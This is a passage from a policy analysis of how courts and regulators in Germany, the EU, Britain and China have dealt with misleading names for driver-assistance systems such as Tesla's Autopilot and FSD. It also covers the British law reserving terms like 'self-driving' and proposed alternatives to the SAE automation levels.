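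An advertisement can break German law if there is a sufficient danger that it will mislead people, even without proof that it has misled anyone. Tesla argued that its customers were well-informed technology enthusiasts. The court held that the page addressed ordinary car buyers, though it accepted that people read more carefully when they are ordering something expensive. The judges counted themselves among those potential buyers and relied on their own understanding of the words. They gave no weight to Tesla's survey because all the respondents already owned Teslas.

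Tesla's comparison with aviation hurt its case. The judges thought most people believe that an aircraft's autopilot takes over completely for parts of a flight. They cited a Wikipedia extract that Tesla had submitted, according to which the pilot is then free to concentrate on other tasks. The court was asking what car buyers believe about autopilots, so it didn't matter whether pilots really stay in charge.

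Tesla also argued that the word "potential" made it obvious the cars could not yet drive themselves. The court thought buyers might conclude that the cars needed only a minor upgrade to do so, or that only regulation prevented it.

A disclaimer at the bottom of the page stated that the "currently activated functions" required active supervision, but not which functions those were, so a buyer couldn't tell whether some autonomous functions were already on. It also stated that official approval might take longer "je nach Rechtsprechung", which means "depending on case law" and looks like a mistranslation of the English "jurisdiction". The court observed that German judges do not approve cars. It disregarded the warnings in the manual and on the touchscreen because customers see those only after buying the car.

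The judges themselves misapplied the SAE levels. They placed the summoning feature at Level 5 because it works with nobody in the car, although it only brings the car across a car park.

#### The reversal on appeal

Tesla appealed and kept advertising "Autopilot" in the meantime, as electrive's *German court deems Tesla Autopilot ads misleading* (2020) noted. To enforce the ban during the appeal, the Wettbewerbszentrale would have had to put up €100,000 as security. Munich's higher regional court then ruled largely in Tesla's favour, according to Basic Thinking (2022). Silicon UK's *Tesla Allowed To Continue Autonomous Driving Advertising In Germany* reports that the Federal Court of Justice rejected the association's complaint on 28 July 2022. Tesla could therefore keep using both phrases.

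The association won on one point. Tesla had to be more careful in describing future features, according to electrive's *Autopilot doesn’t keep quite what it promises in Germany* (2022), which doesn't give the appeal court's reasons. One possible explanation is that a court could check Tesla's promise against the facts, since nobody disputed that the functions promised for the end of 2019 were missing when that date came. But the finding on "Autopilot" depended on what the word suggests to buyers. The first court had drawn mainly on its own judges' impressions, and other judges could reasonably see it differently.

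If that is right, the German and Californian cases both depended on the distinction between what the car could do now and what it would do in the future, but the results for Tesla differed. The company lost in California after defending "Full Self-Driving Capability" as a description of the future, whereas its statements about the future were the part it could not defend in Munich.

### How Europe approves a supervised system

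In the United States, carmakers certify their own vehicles and regulators check them afterwards, whereas in the EU a national authority must grant type approval before a vehicle can be sold. The main rules for supervised systems that steer and control speed together are in the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), which took effect in September 2024. It calls them "driver control assistance systems" and treats them as SAE Level 2.

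UNECE's introduction warns that overtrust is likely to grow as a system improves, so a supervised system must monitor the driver's hands and eyes. Suppose a driver travelling at 100 kilometres per hour looks down to read a message and ignores every warning. The 2024 text sets these latest times for the car to respond:

| Time since she looked away | What the car must do |
|---|---|
| 5 seconds | Tell her to look at the road |
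| 8 seconds | Make the warning more intense, with sound or vibration |
| 13 seconds | Tell her to take control immediately |
| 18 seconds | Begin bringing itself to a safe stop |

She would have travelled 500 metres by the last of these times. UNECE acknowledges that this kind of monitoring cannot directly detect a driver who is looking at the road but thinking about something else.

Regulation 171 also bars carmakers from misleading consumers, in material such as websites and videos, about what a system can do, what its limits are or how automated it is. The introduction adds a non-binding recommendation that carmakers not market a system with terms that "national authorities" have deemed misleading. UNECE doesn't list any such terms, and the binding rule doesn't mention product names. But the recommendation gives weight to a government's opinion of a name even if no court has ruled on it.

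Tesla's system needed exemptions because it did not fit the existing rules. Traficom, the Finnish transport agency, explains that regulators could already approve hands-off driving on motorways. Tesla's system goes further, partly because it can adapt its speed to other traffic when the speed limit is unclear. It needed some of the exemptions because the rules assume separate functions, while Tesla's software works as a single system.

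European law allows a national authority to approve new technology of this kind provisionally, for use in its own country. Ford used this route, known as Article 39, for BlueCruise. Other countries can recognise the approval one by one, but the member states must vote to make it valid throughout the EU.

### The Dutch approval

Tesla applied to the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, which approved the system on 10 April 2026, according to WardsAuto. Although the product's name included "Full Self-Driving", RDW said in its announcement that "a vehicle with FSD Supervised is not self-driving" and that the driver remains responsible. Drivers may take their hands off the wheel but must be able to take hold of it at once, and they may not read a newspaper.

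RDW also warned that the European and American versions use different software and aren't comparable. InsideEVs' *Tesla’s FSD Is Finally Approved In Europe. Only Not Everywhere Yet* described one visible difference in the settings, where the European version has a maximum speed and a "Max Speed Offset" instead of the American speed profiles.

After questions in the Dutch parliament in June, RDW published more about its evidence in *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*. It had spent more than 3,000 hours on its own tests and made over 1,000 test runs. It had also compared data from 1.8 million kilometres driven in Europe with the system to data from recent Teslas without it. Because Tesla had supplied its own data, RDW's specialists checked how the company collected them and reviewed its statistics.

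By then nearly 40,000 Teslas had driven about 24 million kilometres in the Netherlands under the approval, "without any relevant incidents". This suggests that the system does not often fail in obvious ways, but it can't show that the system prevents deaths. Fatal crashes in western Europe happen roughly once every couple of hundred million kilometres, so ordinary cars would probably also have covered 24 million without one. RDW also did not define "relevant".

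RDW also weakened its main safety claim. In April it said the system was safer than other driver-assistance systems because it monitors the driver continuously and strictly. In the later explanation, RDW called it "at least as safe".

Lithuania soon became the first other country to recognise the Dutch approval, followed by Estonia, according to ETSC's *Lithuania and Estonia authorise Tesla FSD with Belgium and Greece fast-tracking* (2026). Regulators in Sweden, Finland, Denmark and Norway were more doubtful. EVMagz, citing Reuters, reports that they questioned how the system handled speed limits and icy roads, and whether the name "Full Self-Driving" could mislead drivers even with "Supervised" added.

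### What Germany and Tesla agreed

On 9 September 2026, Musk spoke with Germany's transport minister, Steffen Bilger. The public learned of the conversation only in late October, when the ministry answered a question from parliament (Hesse 2026, *Teslas Fahrassistent*).

In a statement on 6 October, the ministry called the name "FSD – Full Self-Driving Supervised" misleading because the system does not take over the whole driving task. The driver must pay attention at all times and remains fully responsible. Lambert reports that, according to the ministry, Tesla offered during the September talks to rename the system "Tesla Assisted Driving". The two sides also agreed that the system could exceed the speed limit by up to 10 percent.

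In return, Germany would support EU-wide approval. According to the summary on the ministry's (BMV) page *Aktueller Stand bei der Genehmigung eines Tesla-Assistenzsystems*, Bilger is working to have the system approved across Europe soon. The page calls the product a "Fahrerassistenzsystem", a driver-assistance system.

The ministry's reason for objecting to the name is close to SAE's definition of Level 2. It compared the name with how the system and the driver divide the driving, so it didn't need to show that drivers had been confused. Judge Cox had made the same kind of comparison in California when she found "Full Self-Driving Capability" false. The DMV nevertheless accepted "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", the name the German ministry rejected.

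It is less clear who gave way on speed. Lambert calls the new margin a real concession by Tesla, because the version approved in the Netherlands could exceed the detected speed limit by up to 50 percent. On a street with a limit of 50 kilometres per hour, the new margin reduces the car's top speed from 75 to 55. Hesse writes that Musk apparently obtained concessions, and that description is defensible too. Under the 2024 text of Regulation 171, a system may not let the driver set any default margin above the speed limit, so Germany agreed to support something that the ordinary rules forbade.

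Claims Journal reported the change on 9 October in *Tesla Drops ‘Self-Driving’ Branding to Appease Europe Regulators* (2026), a few days after Tesla began using the new name on its European websites. The German broadcaster ntv called the new name "more honest" in *Tesla nennt Fahrassistent nicht mehr selbstfahrend* (2026).

Tesla's change of attitude since 2016 probably has more to do with its bargaining position than with the arguments, which had hardly changed. In 2016 the KBA could only ask Tesla to drop the name "Autopilot", but in 2026 Tesla needed Germany's vote.

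### What stayed on the German sales page

The old web address for Full Self-Driving in Germany now leads to a page about Tesla Assisted Driving. Lambert describes the change as mostly find-and-replace, since the new page is a translation of Tesla's American one with a different product name. The change looks bigger when the new page is compared with the order page that the Munich court examined.

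| | Order page in the Munich case, 2019 | Sales page, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "Autopilot" and "full potential for autonomous driving" | "Tesla Assisted Driving" |
| What the car does | Drives automatically on motorways; comes to its owner in car parks | Drives "almost anywhere" with minimal intervention |
| Where the driver's role appears | In a note at the bottom of the page | Alongside the main claim, as "active supervision" |
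| The future | Automatic driving in towns by the end of the year | "The future is autonomous", with promotion for Robotaxi and Cybercab |

The current page is clearer about supervision, and it promotes autonomy as Tesla's future without the 2019 page's deadline. But despite the new name, it still gives the impression that the car does nearly all the driving. A buyer could expect to intervene only rarely, and that expectation may be correct but may also make her less attentive.

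Tesla also kept a claim that the system is "7x safer" than human drivers. It explains in a footnote that the comparison is with an estimated American average, which is a poor guide for a German buyer because roads and drivers in Germany are different. RDW's warning against comparing the two versions is another reason to be cautious about applying American results to the European system.

Teoh's survey gives the new name some indirect support, since people expected less from "Driving Assistant Plus" than from "Autopilot". "Assisted driving" also makes it clearer than "assist" alone that the human drives. But that survey and the British one both predate Tesla's new name, so neither tested it. We also don't know how much of the old impression will stay with people who already know the product as FSD.

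### The safety council's objections

The most persistent critic of the approval has been the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a Brussels-based organisation that campaigns for safer roads. Most of its objections would apply whatever the system was called.

ETSC's *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* argues that drivers get worse at supervising a system as it appears more capable, and that monitoring can reduce this effect but not remove it. UNECE describes the same tendency in its introduction to Regulation 171, so the dispute is mainly about whether monitoring is enough. The absence of reported incidents in the Netherlands doesn't settle that, because it doesn't show how attentive the drivers were.

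ETSC also disputes RDW's statement that using the system correctly "makes a positive contribution to road safety". In a template letter to transport ministers, ETSC wrote that no public evidence supports this statement, and that independent research had found no safety benefit from assisted driving beyond that of the crash-avoidance technology EU law already requires. In response to wider demands for openness, RDW said it can't always publish details because manufacturers give it commercially sensitive information. Such confidentiality is normal in type approval, but it means that outsiders must trust RDW's judgement about a claim they can't check. The claim also depends on correct use, which requires drivers to supervise the system well, and ETSC doubts that they do.

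The letter also mentions two American investigations of FSD, one into cars running red lights and one into failures to warn the driver. This objection is weaker because the European software is different, though ETSC adds that footage from Dutch roads also shows risky behaviour.

Another ETSC letter, *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems*, argues that the system appears to go beyond even the next planned changes to Regulation 171. If so, the exemption would let one company's product exceed rules that countries are still negotiating. Exemptions exist to allow new technology before the rules cover it, so this alone isn't improper, but it makes published evidence more important.

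Another question is who will watch for problems once cars in many countries run the same software. RDW now has Tesla report once a month instead of once a year. At a meeting on 1 July, a Swiss representative asked whether RDW would also analyse incidents for countries that adopt its approval. According to ETSC, RDW answered that it would contact the authorities of the country concerned and discuss the situation. ETSC makes a strong argument that independent investigators should treat crashes involving these cars more like aviation accidents, since a fault in one car's software is present in every other car that runs it. The name change does not address that argument.

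Tesla's changes to the product answer safety concerns better than its general reply that the driver remains responsible. Under pressure from France, Germany and other countries, Tesla tightened its driver monitoring and reduced the speed margin, according to Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla’s Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026). These changes meet some of ETSC's concerns, though a car that can go 10 percent over the limit can still help its driver speed.

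### The position before the vote

The EU had not voted on the system by 5 December 2026. The decision belongs to the Technical Committee on Motor Vehicles, on which every member state sits. According to Faisal (2026), in *EU May Finally Vote on Tesla's Assisted-Driving System on December 15*, the committee had discussed the system at two meetings, and its next meeting had moved from 1 December to 7 December and then to 15 December. A possible vote appeared on the draft agenda for the first time.

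Approval needs at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65 percent of the EU's population. The Netherlands and nearly a dozen other countries had approved the system nationally, but most of them are small. Prior (2026) counted 12 countries supporting Tesla in late November, after Italy endorsed the system. France would be the thirteenth by that count. Germany, France and Italy are especially important for meeting the population requirement because together they have nearly half of the EU's people.

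France had been one of the system's main critics. Its transport minister, Philippe Tabarot, refused to accept it in July, and in September the government said it would carry out its own tests. On 4 December he announced that France would vote in favour. His ministry asked Tesla to monitor the system more closely in France and attend promptly to feedback from French drivers.

*Tesla Assisted Driving* (Jakobi) reports that the European Commission still wanted further safety-related changes before EU-wide approval. If the member states vote yes, Tesla may offer the system throughout the EU, but *La France votera pour la conduite assistée de Tesla dans l’UE* (Loupia, 2026) notes that the company will decide when to activate it in France and on which cars. A rejection would cancel the national approvals, including the Dutch one, and drivers who already use the system would lose it.

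## British and Chinese rules on who may use the words

Tesla's new European name also applies in Britain, which is outside the EU. TechRadar's *Tesla's Full Self-Driving is dead in the UK and Europe* attributes the change to pressure from Germany, but British law would probably have required it within months. From 7 January 2027, it will be a crime in Great Britain to market a car to drivers as "self-driving" unless the government has officially recognised that it can drive itself. In April 2025, China's industry ministry told carmakers to stop using similar words for driver assistance.

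### A legal test for "self-driving"

The British rules are based on the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, which became law in May 2024. Under section 1, a vehicle "satisfies the self-driving test" if it was designed or adapted so that one of its features will let it travel autonomously, and if it can do so safely and legally.

Parliament defined each of these adverbs. A vehicle travels "autonomously" if its equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention". It travels "safely" if it meets an acceptably safe standard, and "legally" if its risk of committing a traffic offence is acceptably low.

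The first condition resembles an SAE level, which depends on what the maker intended. The second has no counterpart in J3016, because it requires the transport secretary to judge whether the vehicle can do what its maker designed it to do. Tesla's FSD would fail the test however well it drove, because Tesla requires the driver to monitor the road. A prototype taxi with no steering wheel would also fail until the transport secretary was satisfied that it was safe enough.

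One feature that works in only a few places is enough for a vehicle to pass the test, so each authorisation must identify the feature, how to switch it on and off, and where and when it passes. It must also specify whether the feature needs a "user-in-charge".

### Who answers for the driving

A user-in-charge is someone in a position to control the car who isn't doing so because an authorised feature is driving. Under section 47, the user-in-charge commits no offence if the feature breaks the speed limit. The government can instead fine the "authorised self-driving entity", a company with general responsibility for making sure the vehicle still passes the test. The government can also suspend or withdraw the authorisation.

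She still counts as the driver for other purposes. Her immunity covers only how the car drives, so it wouldn't protect her if she were drunk. It also doesn't cover unpaid tolls or a badly parked car that she chooses to leave. She also loses it if she tampers with the equipment to make the feature work where it isn't authorised.

The car may also issue a "transition demand", which gives her a set time to take over. If she does nothing, her immunity ends when the time runs out. But the government must set requirements meant to ensure, as far as is reasonably practicable, that the car deals safely with a user who doesn't respond. If the car breaches those requirements, she keeps her immunity for what happens as a result. This is close to the design that Inagaki and Sheridan preferred to SAE's Level 3.

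Other authorised features will not need a user-in-charge. The Act lets the government license operators for those journeys, and an operator would be responsible for detecting and dealing with problems.

Authorisation therefore changes what a person can safely assume about her legal position. If a dealer describes an unauthorised car as "self-driving" and the buyer looks away from the road, she is still legally the driver, and no self-driving entity is responsible for what the car does.

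### The eight reserved terms

Section 78 of the Act lets the transport secretary reserve words, symbols or marks for authorised vehicles. The government did so in the Automated Vehicles (Marketing Restrictions) Regulations 2026. The UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles (Marketing Restrictions) Regulations 2026 Work package* (2026) records that the regulations became law on 1 July and went before both Houses on 7 July. The period for objections ended on 17 October, and the regulations take effect on 7 January 2027.

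The regulations are short. The first clause deals with the title, the start date and the area covered, which is England, Wales and Scotland. The second does the work, in three parts:

1. It lists the reserved terms: "automated", "automated driving", "autonomous", "autonomous driving", "drive autonomously", "drive itself", "driverless" and "self-driving".
2. It limits two of them. "Automated" and "autonomous" are reserved only when they describe a vehicle as a whole or its overall driving functionality or capability, according to Osborne Clarke's *Advertising and Marketing* (2026). A company may still advertise automated windscreen wipers or autonomous emergency braking.
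3. It extends the list to other grammatical forms, such as "drives itself" and "self-driven".

The Department for Transport's draft *Automated Vehicles (Marketing Restrictions) Regulations 2026*, published in June 2025, had the same eight terms but differed in the second part, where it reserved the two adjectives "only when used to describe a vehicle as a whole". An advertiser could have argued that "autonomous capability" described a system inside the car, and the final wording removes that argument.

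The Law Commissions, the official bodies that review the law in England and Wales and in Scotland, had recommended a shorter list in 2022: "self-drive", "self-driving", "drive itself", "driverless" and "automated vehicle", with a power to add more. *Automated vehicles* (2025), the consultation paper from CCAV, the transport department's automated-vehicles unit, explains why the government went further. The government considered "autonomous driving" especially likely to confuse people because the adjective describes the driving rather than a part of the car. It left out "travel autonomously", the phrase used in the Act's test, as too legalistic to appeal to buyers.

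"Autopilot" is also missing from the list, because CCAV thought a company might be able to use that name, and others like it, without misleading anyone. The list therefore separates Tesla's two names much as Judge Cox did in California. "Full Self-Driving" contains a reserved term, so a British company can't use it for driver assistance, even with a qualifier in brackets. "Autopilot" is ambiguous and has to be judged by how the company uses it.

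That is a tidy legal distinction, but it doesn't match what people get wrong, since "Autopilot" also did badly in the department's own survey.

### Using a reserved term

Part 4 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* creates two offences. A business commits the first, under section 78, if it uses a reserved term to promote or supply a vehicle that isn't authorised. The offence also covers equipment and software, such as a kit sold "to make your car self-driving".

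The offence applies only if the business directed the term at an "end-user" or potential end-user, meaning someone who uses the vehicle on the road for purposes other than developing, making or selling it. It must also have been reasonable to expect that people in Great Britain would see the term. According to CCAV, the offence does not cover academic discussion or messages to investors.

Under section 78, prosecutors don't have to show that the term misled anybody, a question that California's regulator and Tesla argued over for years. A company therefore can't escape the section by explaining elsewhere that the driver must pay attention, which was Tesla's main defence.

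CCAV concluded that advertising "future self-driving capability, subject to regulatory approval" would be an offence. Even a true statement can be an offence if it uses a reserved term for an unauthorised car, as when a carmaker says on television that it has applied for authorisation to let its car drive itself. CCAV's reason is that viewers may remember only the association between the car and self-driving. The same statement would be lawful in a press release about a car not yet on the market.

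The Act allows three defences:

- The term had nothing to do with automation, and nobody could reasonably have thought it did. "Self-drive van hire" means that the customer does the driving.
- The business aimed the term only at people outside Great Britain. It must also have taken all reasonable precautions to keep British drivers from seeing it, or to make clear that it wasn't meant for them.
- The business neither makes nor supplies the vehicle, another business wrote the advertisement, and it had no reason to suspect an offence. This protects a newspaper until the regulator notifies it that an advertisement is illegal.

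### Confusing drivers without using a reserved term

Under section 79, a business commits a second offence if it promotes any product or service in a way likely to confuse drivers about whether an unauthorised vehicle can travel "autonomously, safely and legally". The section has no list of words, and pictures count too. CCAV gives the example of a car insurance advertisement that shows an unauthorised car operating without a driver.

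The court must assume that an unauthorised vehicle can't drive itself, so a company can't defend itself by proving that its car drives well. But it does have a defence if it took all reasonable precautions to prevent confusion, so clear warnings matter under section 79, though not under section 78.

The Act doesn't define confusion. The Advertising Standards Authority (ASA), the advertising industry's independent regulator, asked about this in its consultation response (ASA, 2025). It said it would probably judge a potentially confusing advertisement under rules based on consumer law. The test under those rules is whether the advertisement would lead an average consumer, who is reasonably well informed and observant, to make a buying decision they wouldn't otherwise have made. The ASA recognised that the new offences are about public safety as well as purchases, and asked how relevant the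 average consumer would still be.

An advertisement that the average buyer understands could still persuade a small minority to stop watching the road, endangering themselves and others. A court might miss this risk if it considered only the average buyer, but it could convict almost any advertiser if it counted every misunderstanding.

### Three advertisements

Suppose that in February 2027 a company sells British drivers an unauthorised Level 2 car called the Comet.

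| Advertisement | Reserved-term offence | Confusion offence |
|---|---|---|
| "The Comet is self-driving, under your supervision." | Yes | Uncertain |
| A film of the owner reading a newspaper at the wheel as the car crosses a city, with the words "The Comet knows the way home" | No | Probably |
| "The Comet has autonomous emergency braking." | No | Probably not |

The first advertisement uses "self-driving", which is on the list of reserved terms, and CCAV says that a caveat about human supervision makes no difference. Nobody in Britain will therefore need to debate whether the advertisement is also confusing, which depends on how well the rest of it explains the driver's job. California and Germany reached opposite conclusions about very similar wording.

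The film uses no reserved term, so the list doesn't cover it. A prosecutor would have to use the confusion offence and persuade a court that viewers would think the owner could safely read. This kind of marketing, which resembles the AAA Foundation's "AutonoDrive" video, may do more harm than a misleading name.

The third advertisement is lawful because it uses "autonomous" to describe one safety feature. The company would commit the first offence if it changed the wording to "autonomous driving when you need it most".

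Taxis are harder to classify. CCAV says that a company may advertise a "self-driving trial" to passengers while a safety driver sits at the wheel, because neither the passengers nor the safety driver count as end-users. This reasoning fits section 78, which concerns users of *the* vehicle in the advertisement. But section 79, the confusion offence, concerns communications directed at users of *a* road vehicle, and most taxi advertisements reach many drivers. On a strict reading, the offence could apply to advertising that CCAV considers lawful.

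The government seems to expect the confusion offence in section 79 to apply to some taxi marketing. Respondents had suggested reserving "robotaxi" and "AI driver", but ministers left both terms to that offence, according to Solicitors Journal's *New regulations protect terms for vehicles*.

### Penalties and enforcers

The maximum penalty for either offence is an unlimited fine and two years in prison. Directors and managers are personally liable if they agreed to the offence or if it resulted from their neglect. A company can commit either offence from anywhere in the world.

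The transport secretary must enforce both sections, though the department's agencies are likely to do the daily work. They can accept a company's promise to change its marketing or ask a court for an injunction. If the court finds that the company committed an offence, it can also order a corrective statement. A prosecution must begin within 12 months of the prosecutor discovering the offence and within three years of the offence itself.

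The largest financial penalty comes from a different law. According to Morgan Lewis' *New Restrictions on Advertising Self-Driving Vehicles in the UK* (2026), the same advertisement may also break the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, which forbids businesses from misleading consumers. Under that act, the Competition and Markets Authority can fine a business up to 10 percent of its worldwide turnover without going to court first.

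The ASA can also have an advertisement changed or withdrawn, and it requires the advertiser to prove that it complies. The ASA told the government that it lacked both the resources and the expertise to prosecute, and asked who would handle the new offences day to day. The minister for roads, Simon Lightwood, was still considering further guidance in July 2026, according to the Transport Committee's *Letter from the Minister for Roads and Buses* (2026).

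### What respondents wanted changed

Lightwood told the committee that most respondents supported the plan, including large automated-vehicle companies, insurers and road safety organisations. The companies' support is unsurprising, because the rules stop competitors from using the words for cheaper driver-assistance systems, a practice Waymo complained about in 2021.

Most of the detailed objections were about where the rules stop applying. In *AVs* (2025), techUK, a trade association for technology companies, asked whether a bus company would be an end-user if a "self-driving vehicle" sticker on a trial bus misled one of its employees. techUK also asked about a firm that already runs driverless cars abroad and brings nearly identical ones to Britain with safety drivers. British drivers might see the firm's foreign advertisements and think the cars in Britain were authorised.

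The law firm DWF wanted the list of terms to cover other languages. The government limited it to English, the language in which researchers had studied how consumers understand the terms. Misleading advertisements in Welsh or any other language can still fall under the confusion offence. DWF's *Is public confidence slowing the development of self driving cars* (2025) also supported a standard mark for self-driving vehicles, if one were developed.

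ITS UK (2025), which represents the transport technology industry, asked whether a company could call a car "self-driving" if it drives itself only in certain conditions. If so, two cars could both have that label even though one was far more limited. ITS UK also asked to what extent a vehicle is "driverless" if a remote operator can intervene.

Under the Act, the answer to the first question favours the company, because both offences concern only vehicles that are not authorised. If a car has an authorised feature for motorway traffic jams and a supervised Level 2 system for city streets, its maker can call it "self-driving" without committing the first offence. The second offence doesn't apply either, even if the advertisement shows the car driving itself through a town where its owner would have to watch the road. General consumer law would still forbid a false claim.

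The carmaker Stellantis already uses the name "AutoDrive" for a system that combines Level 2 and Level 3 functions, and ETSC (2025) objected to the name in its response to the consultation. Britain authorises individual features, much as SAE classifies them, but it allows the words to be used for the whole car.

The government could fix this without a new Act, because section 78 allows it to reserve a term for authorised vehicles of a particular description. It could, for instance, reserve "driverless" for vehicles with a feature that needs no user-in-charge. The draft regulations made no such distinction.

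### Words that few cars can use

When the rules take effect, few if any cars will be entitled to the reserved words. The transport secretary can't authorise any vehicle until Parliament has approved the statement of safety principles. In June, Lightwood (2026) announced a government consultation on a draft in *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles*. The consultation ran until 9 September. The government expected to complete the whole framework in late 2027, according to the Transport Committee's *Letter from the Minister for Roads and Buses, Department for Transport* (2026).

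The Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 requires the transport secretary to keep a list of vehicles that can safely drive themselves. Until the authorisation scheme replaces this list, only vehicles on it may carry the reserved terms.

Driverless taxis may arrive before the authorisations. Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026) reports that the government invited operators in May to join a pilot scheme for taxi and bus services, with the first passenger services expected by the end of 2026. A company in that scheme could carry passengers with nobody at the wheel and still be unable to sell the same car to private buyers as "driverless".

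Restricting the term "self-driving" before any car qualifies for it is probably worth the awkward period that results. If the government waited until the first car qualified, companies could go on using the term for driver assistance, and the first authorised car would enter the market under a term that buyers had learned to distrust. The early restriction mainly disadvantages companies with a capable system awaiting approval, since they can't advertise it as self-driving even though it is.

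CCAV compares the reserved terms to "taxi", which British law already restricts in some advertisements for vehicles without a taxi licence. But people knew what a taxi was before the law protected the word, whereas British drivers will have to learn the legal meaning of "self-driving" while hardly any car on sale fits it.

### China's instructions to carmakers

China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which regulates carmakers, issued instructions on the use of the words. CCAV described the events in its consultation paper, drawing on reports by Reuters and the website CarNewsChina.

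In February 2025 the ministry issued a regulation that prohibited companies from naming or marketing driver assistance in a way that suggested it could be used as autonomous driving. CCAV cites a Reuters article for this regulation, but the article's headline is about a requirement for official approval of software upgrades to such systems. The ministry was therefore regulating both what companies said about their systems and how they changed them.

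On 29 March a Xiaomi SU7, an electric car made by the Chinese phone company, crashed, killing three students. It had been in a driver-assistance mode called "Navigation on Autopilot". On 16 April, amid public concern about the crash, the ministry issued updated guidance against advertising driver assistance with terms such as "autonomous driving", "smart driving" and "intelligent driving".

China was therefore already regulating names before the crash. The crash seems to have made the ministry more specific, since the February rule had set a general principle and the April guidance named particular terms.

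CCAV presents the crash as an example of what driver confusion can lead to. That may be right, but CCAV doesn't report what the driver believed. A mode with "Autopilot" in its name was on before the collision, but as in George McGee's case, that doesn't show the name was responsible.

Carmakers responded quickly. By June 2025 Xiaomi had renamed its "Pilot Pro" system "Assisted Driving Pro" and replaced "autonomous driving" with "assisted driving" on its website. Other carmakers made similar changes, and their sales staff stressed to customers that drivers must supervise the systems fully. At the Shanghai motor show that spring, executives from several companies acknowledged that the public needed more accurate information.

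### A word list and a ministry's instruction

The Chinese ministry named the terms 18 days after the crash. Britain's ban will take effect almost five years after the Law Commissions recommended it. British companies used the time to question the definitions and obtain exceptions. They also know in advance which words are reserved, which defences they have, and that a court will decide any dispute. A minister who wants to add a word must first consult, then make new regulations.

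China's guidance also covers vaguer terms such as "smart driving" and "intelligent driving", which don't claim that a car needs no supervision. Neither term is reserved in Britain, so a British carmaker could use either for a Level 2 system unless the advertisement as a whole was likely to confuse drivers. The Chinese approach makes sense if buyers take such words as a hint that the car can drive without supervision, but it also prevents companies from using some arguably accurate words, such as "intelligent" for software that can follow a route through a city.

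A ministry that approves cars as well as issuing guidance on how to advertise them has strong leverage over carmakers, who have good reason to follow the guidance if they will soon need its permission for a software upgrade. Tesla gave up its product name in Europe under similar pressure. Britain is creating similar leverage through authorisation, but it will apply mainly to companies that want to sell automated driving. Companies that sell only driver assistance have no authorisation to lose, so the threat of prosecution matters more for them.

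The British system has one clear advantage for buyers, because it lets the reserved words identify authorised cars. Once authorisations begin, a driver who sees "self-driving" in an advertisement will be able to look the car up in a public register that names the company responsible for it. Guidance that only stops companies from using certain words for driver assistance doesn't give buyers such a register.

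### Whether drivers understand more

The British rules can't have changed anyone's understanding yet, because they haven't taken effect. Two earlier surveys provide a baseline for measuring any later change. In 2018 Thatcham Research, a car safety organisation, and two crash-testing programmes surveyed 1,567 car owners in seven countries. CCAV reports that 71 percent of them, and 53 percent of those in the UK, believed they could already buy a car that drives itself. Thatcham surveyed 2,000 British owners in 2022 and found that 52 percent believed the same.

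The second survey defined a car that can "drive itself" as one that drives completely autonomously and as safely as a competent human, so a loose reading of the phrase doesn't explain the result. Among people aged 17 to 25, the figure was 77 percent. But neither result shows that carmakers' wording caused the mistake. People could also have got the idea from robotaxi news, which the new rules don't restrict.

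A larger government survey in 2023 suggests that enthusiasm for technology doesn't make people better informed about the law. Of 4,027 people, 26 percent thought a vehicle could legally drive itself at the time, 24 percent thought it couldn't, and half weren't sure. Self-described early adopters of technology, who may be the most likely to buy an advanced system, were more likely than others to think it could.

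CCAV's evidence on China, published less than two months after the April guidance, covers what companies called their systems and what their sales staff said. It has no figures on what Chinese drivers understood before or after the change. The new name alone doesn't show whether Xiaomi owners now watch the road more carefully than they did under "Pilot Pro".

Repeating Thatcham's question in Britain after January 2027 would be cheap but could give a misleading answer. If driverless taxis are running in British cities by then, more people may believe that cars can drive themselves, and they will be partly right. A better survey would ask owners what they have to do in their own car while its system is on, and start before the old advertisements disappear.

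## Proposals to replace or supplement the SAE levels

British law will separate cars officially classed as self-driving from all others, while SAE's standard, J3016, has six levels. Other proposals range from a two-way split to a list of 23 feature names. Most are meant to tell the person in the driver's seat what she has to do, the point on which carmakers had noticed the most confusion about J3016. Barbara Wendling told SAE International in 2021 that the committee had received few complaints about its simplified chart for the public, but several critics had already started designing alternatives from the driver's point of view.

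*Driving Automation Definitions*, a page on law professor Bryant Walker Smith's website, keeps the SAE levels and adds a one-sentence rule to explain them: "If you're expected to pay attention, you're still driving." California's DMV planned to call Smith as a witness against Tesla. NHTSA also keeps the level numbers, but its plain-language version describes Levels 0, 1 and 2 with the phrase "You drive, you monitor". It calls Level 2 "Additional Driver Assistance", which avoids the word "automation" in SAE's name for the level.

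### Mobileye's eyes and hands

Mobileye, which supplies carmakers with cameras, chips and driving software, presented its own scheme at the CES technology show in 2023. Its chief executive, Amnon Shashua, said the SAE levels were "good for engineers" but that the industry needed "a product-oriented language", according to Mobileye's *Hands-Off, Eyes-Off Taxonomy for Automated Driving* (2023). Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz (2023), in *Defining a New Taxonomy for Consumer Autonomous Vehicles*, set out four categories:

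- Eyes-on/hands-on: the person drives, and the system steps in occasionally, for example to brake in an emergency.
- Eyes-on/hands-off: the system drives in certain conditions while the person watches the road.
- Eyes-off/hands-off: nobody has to watch, but a qualified driver must still sit behind the wheel.
- No driver: a robotaxi, which a remote operator can help when it gets stuck.

The eyes-off category merges SAE's Levels 3 and 4. SAE allows a Level 3 car to stop in its lane if nobody takes over. Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz consider that unsafe, so they require an eyes-off car to be able to reach the shoulder by itself. It needs the driver only for problems that arise at a standstill, such as a police officer directing traffic. They also want the system to work on freeways at up to 80 miles per hour, because one limited to 40 would return control to the driver whenever traffic sped up.

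A buyer can easily understand a scheme based on where her eyes and hands have to be. But this one gives hands as much weight as eyes, although hands matter less. Tesla once told FSD drivers to keep their hands on the wheel and later came to rely more on the cabin camera to monitor drivers. That change would move FSD from "hands-on" to "hands-off", even though its drivers had to watch the road throughout.

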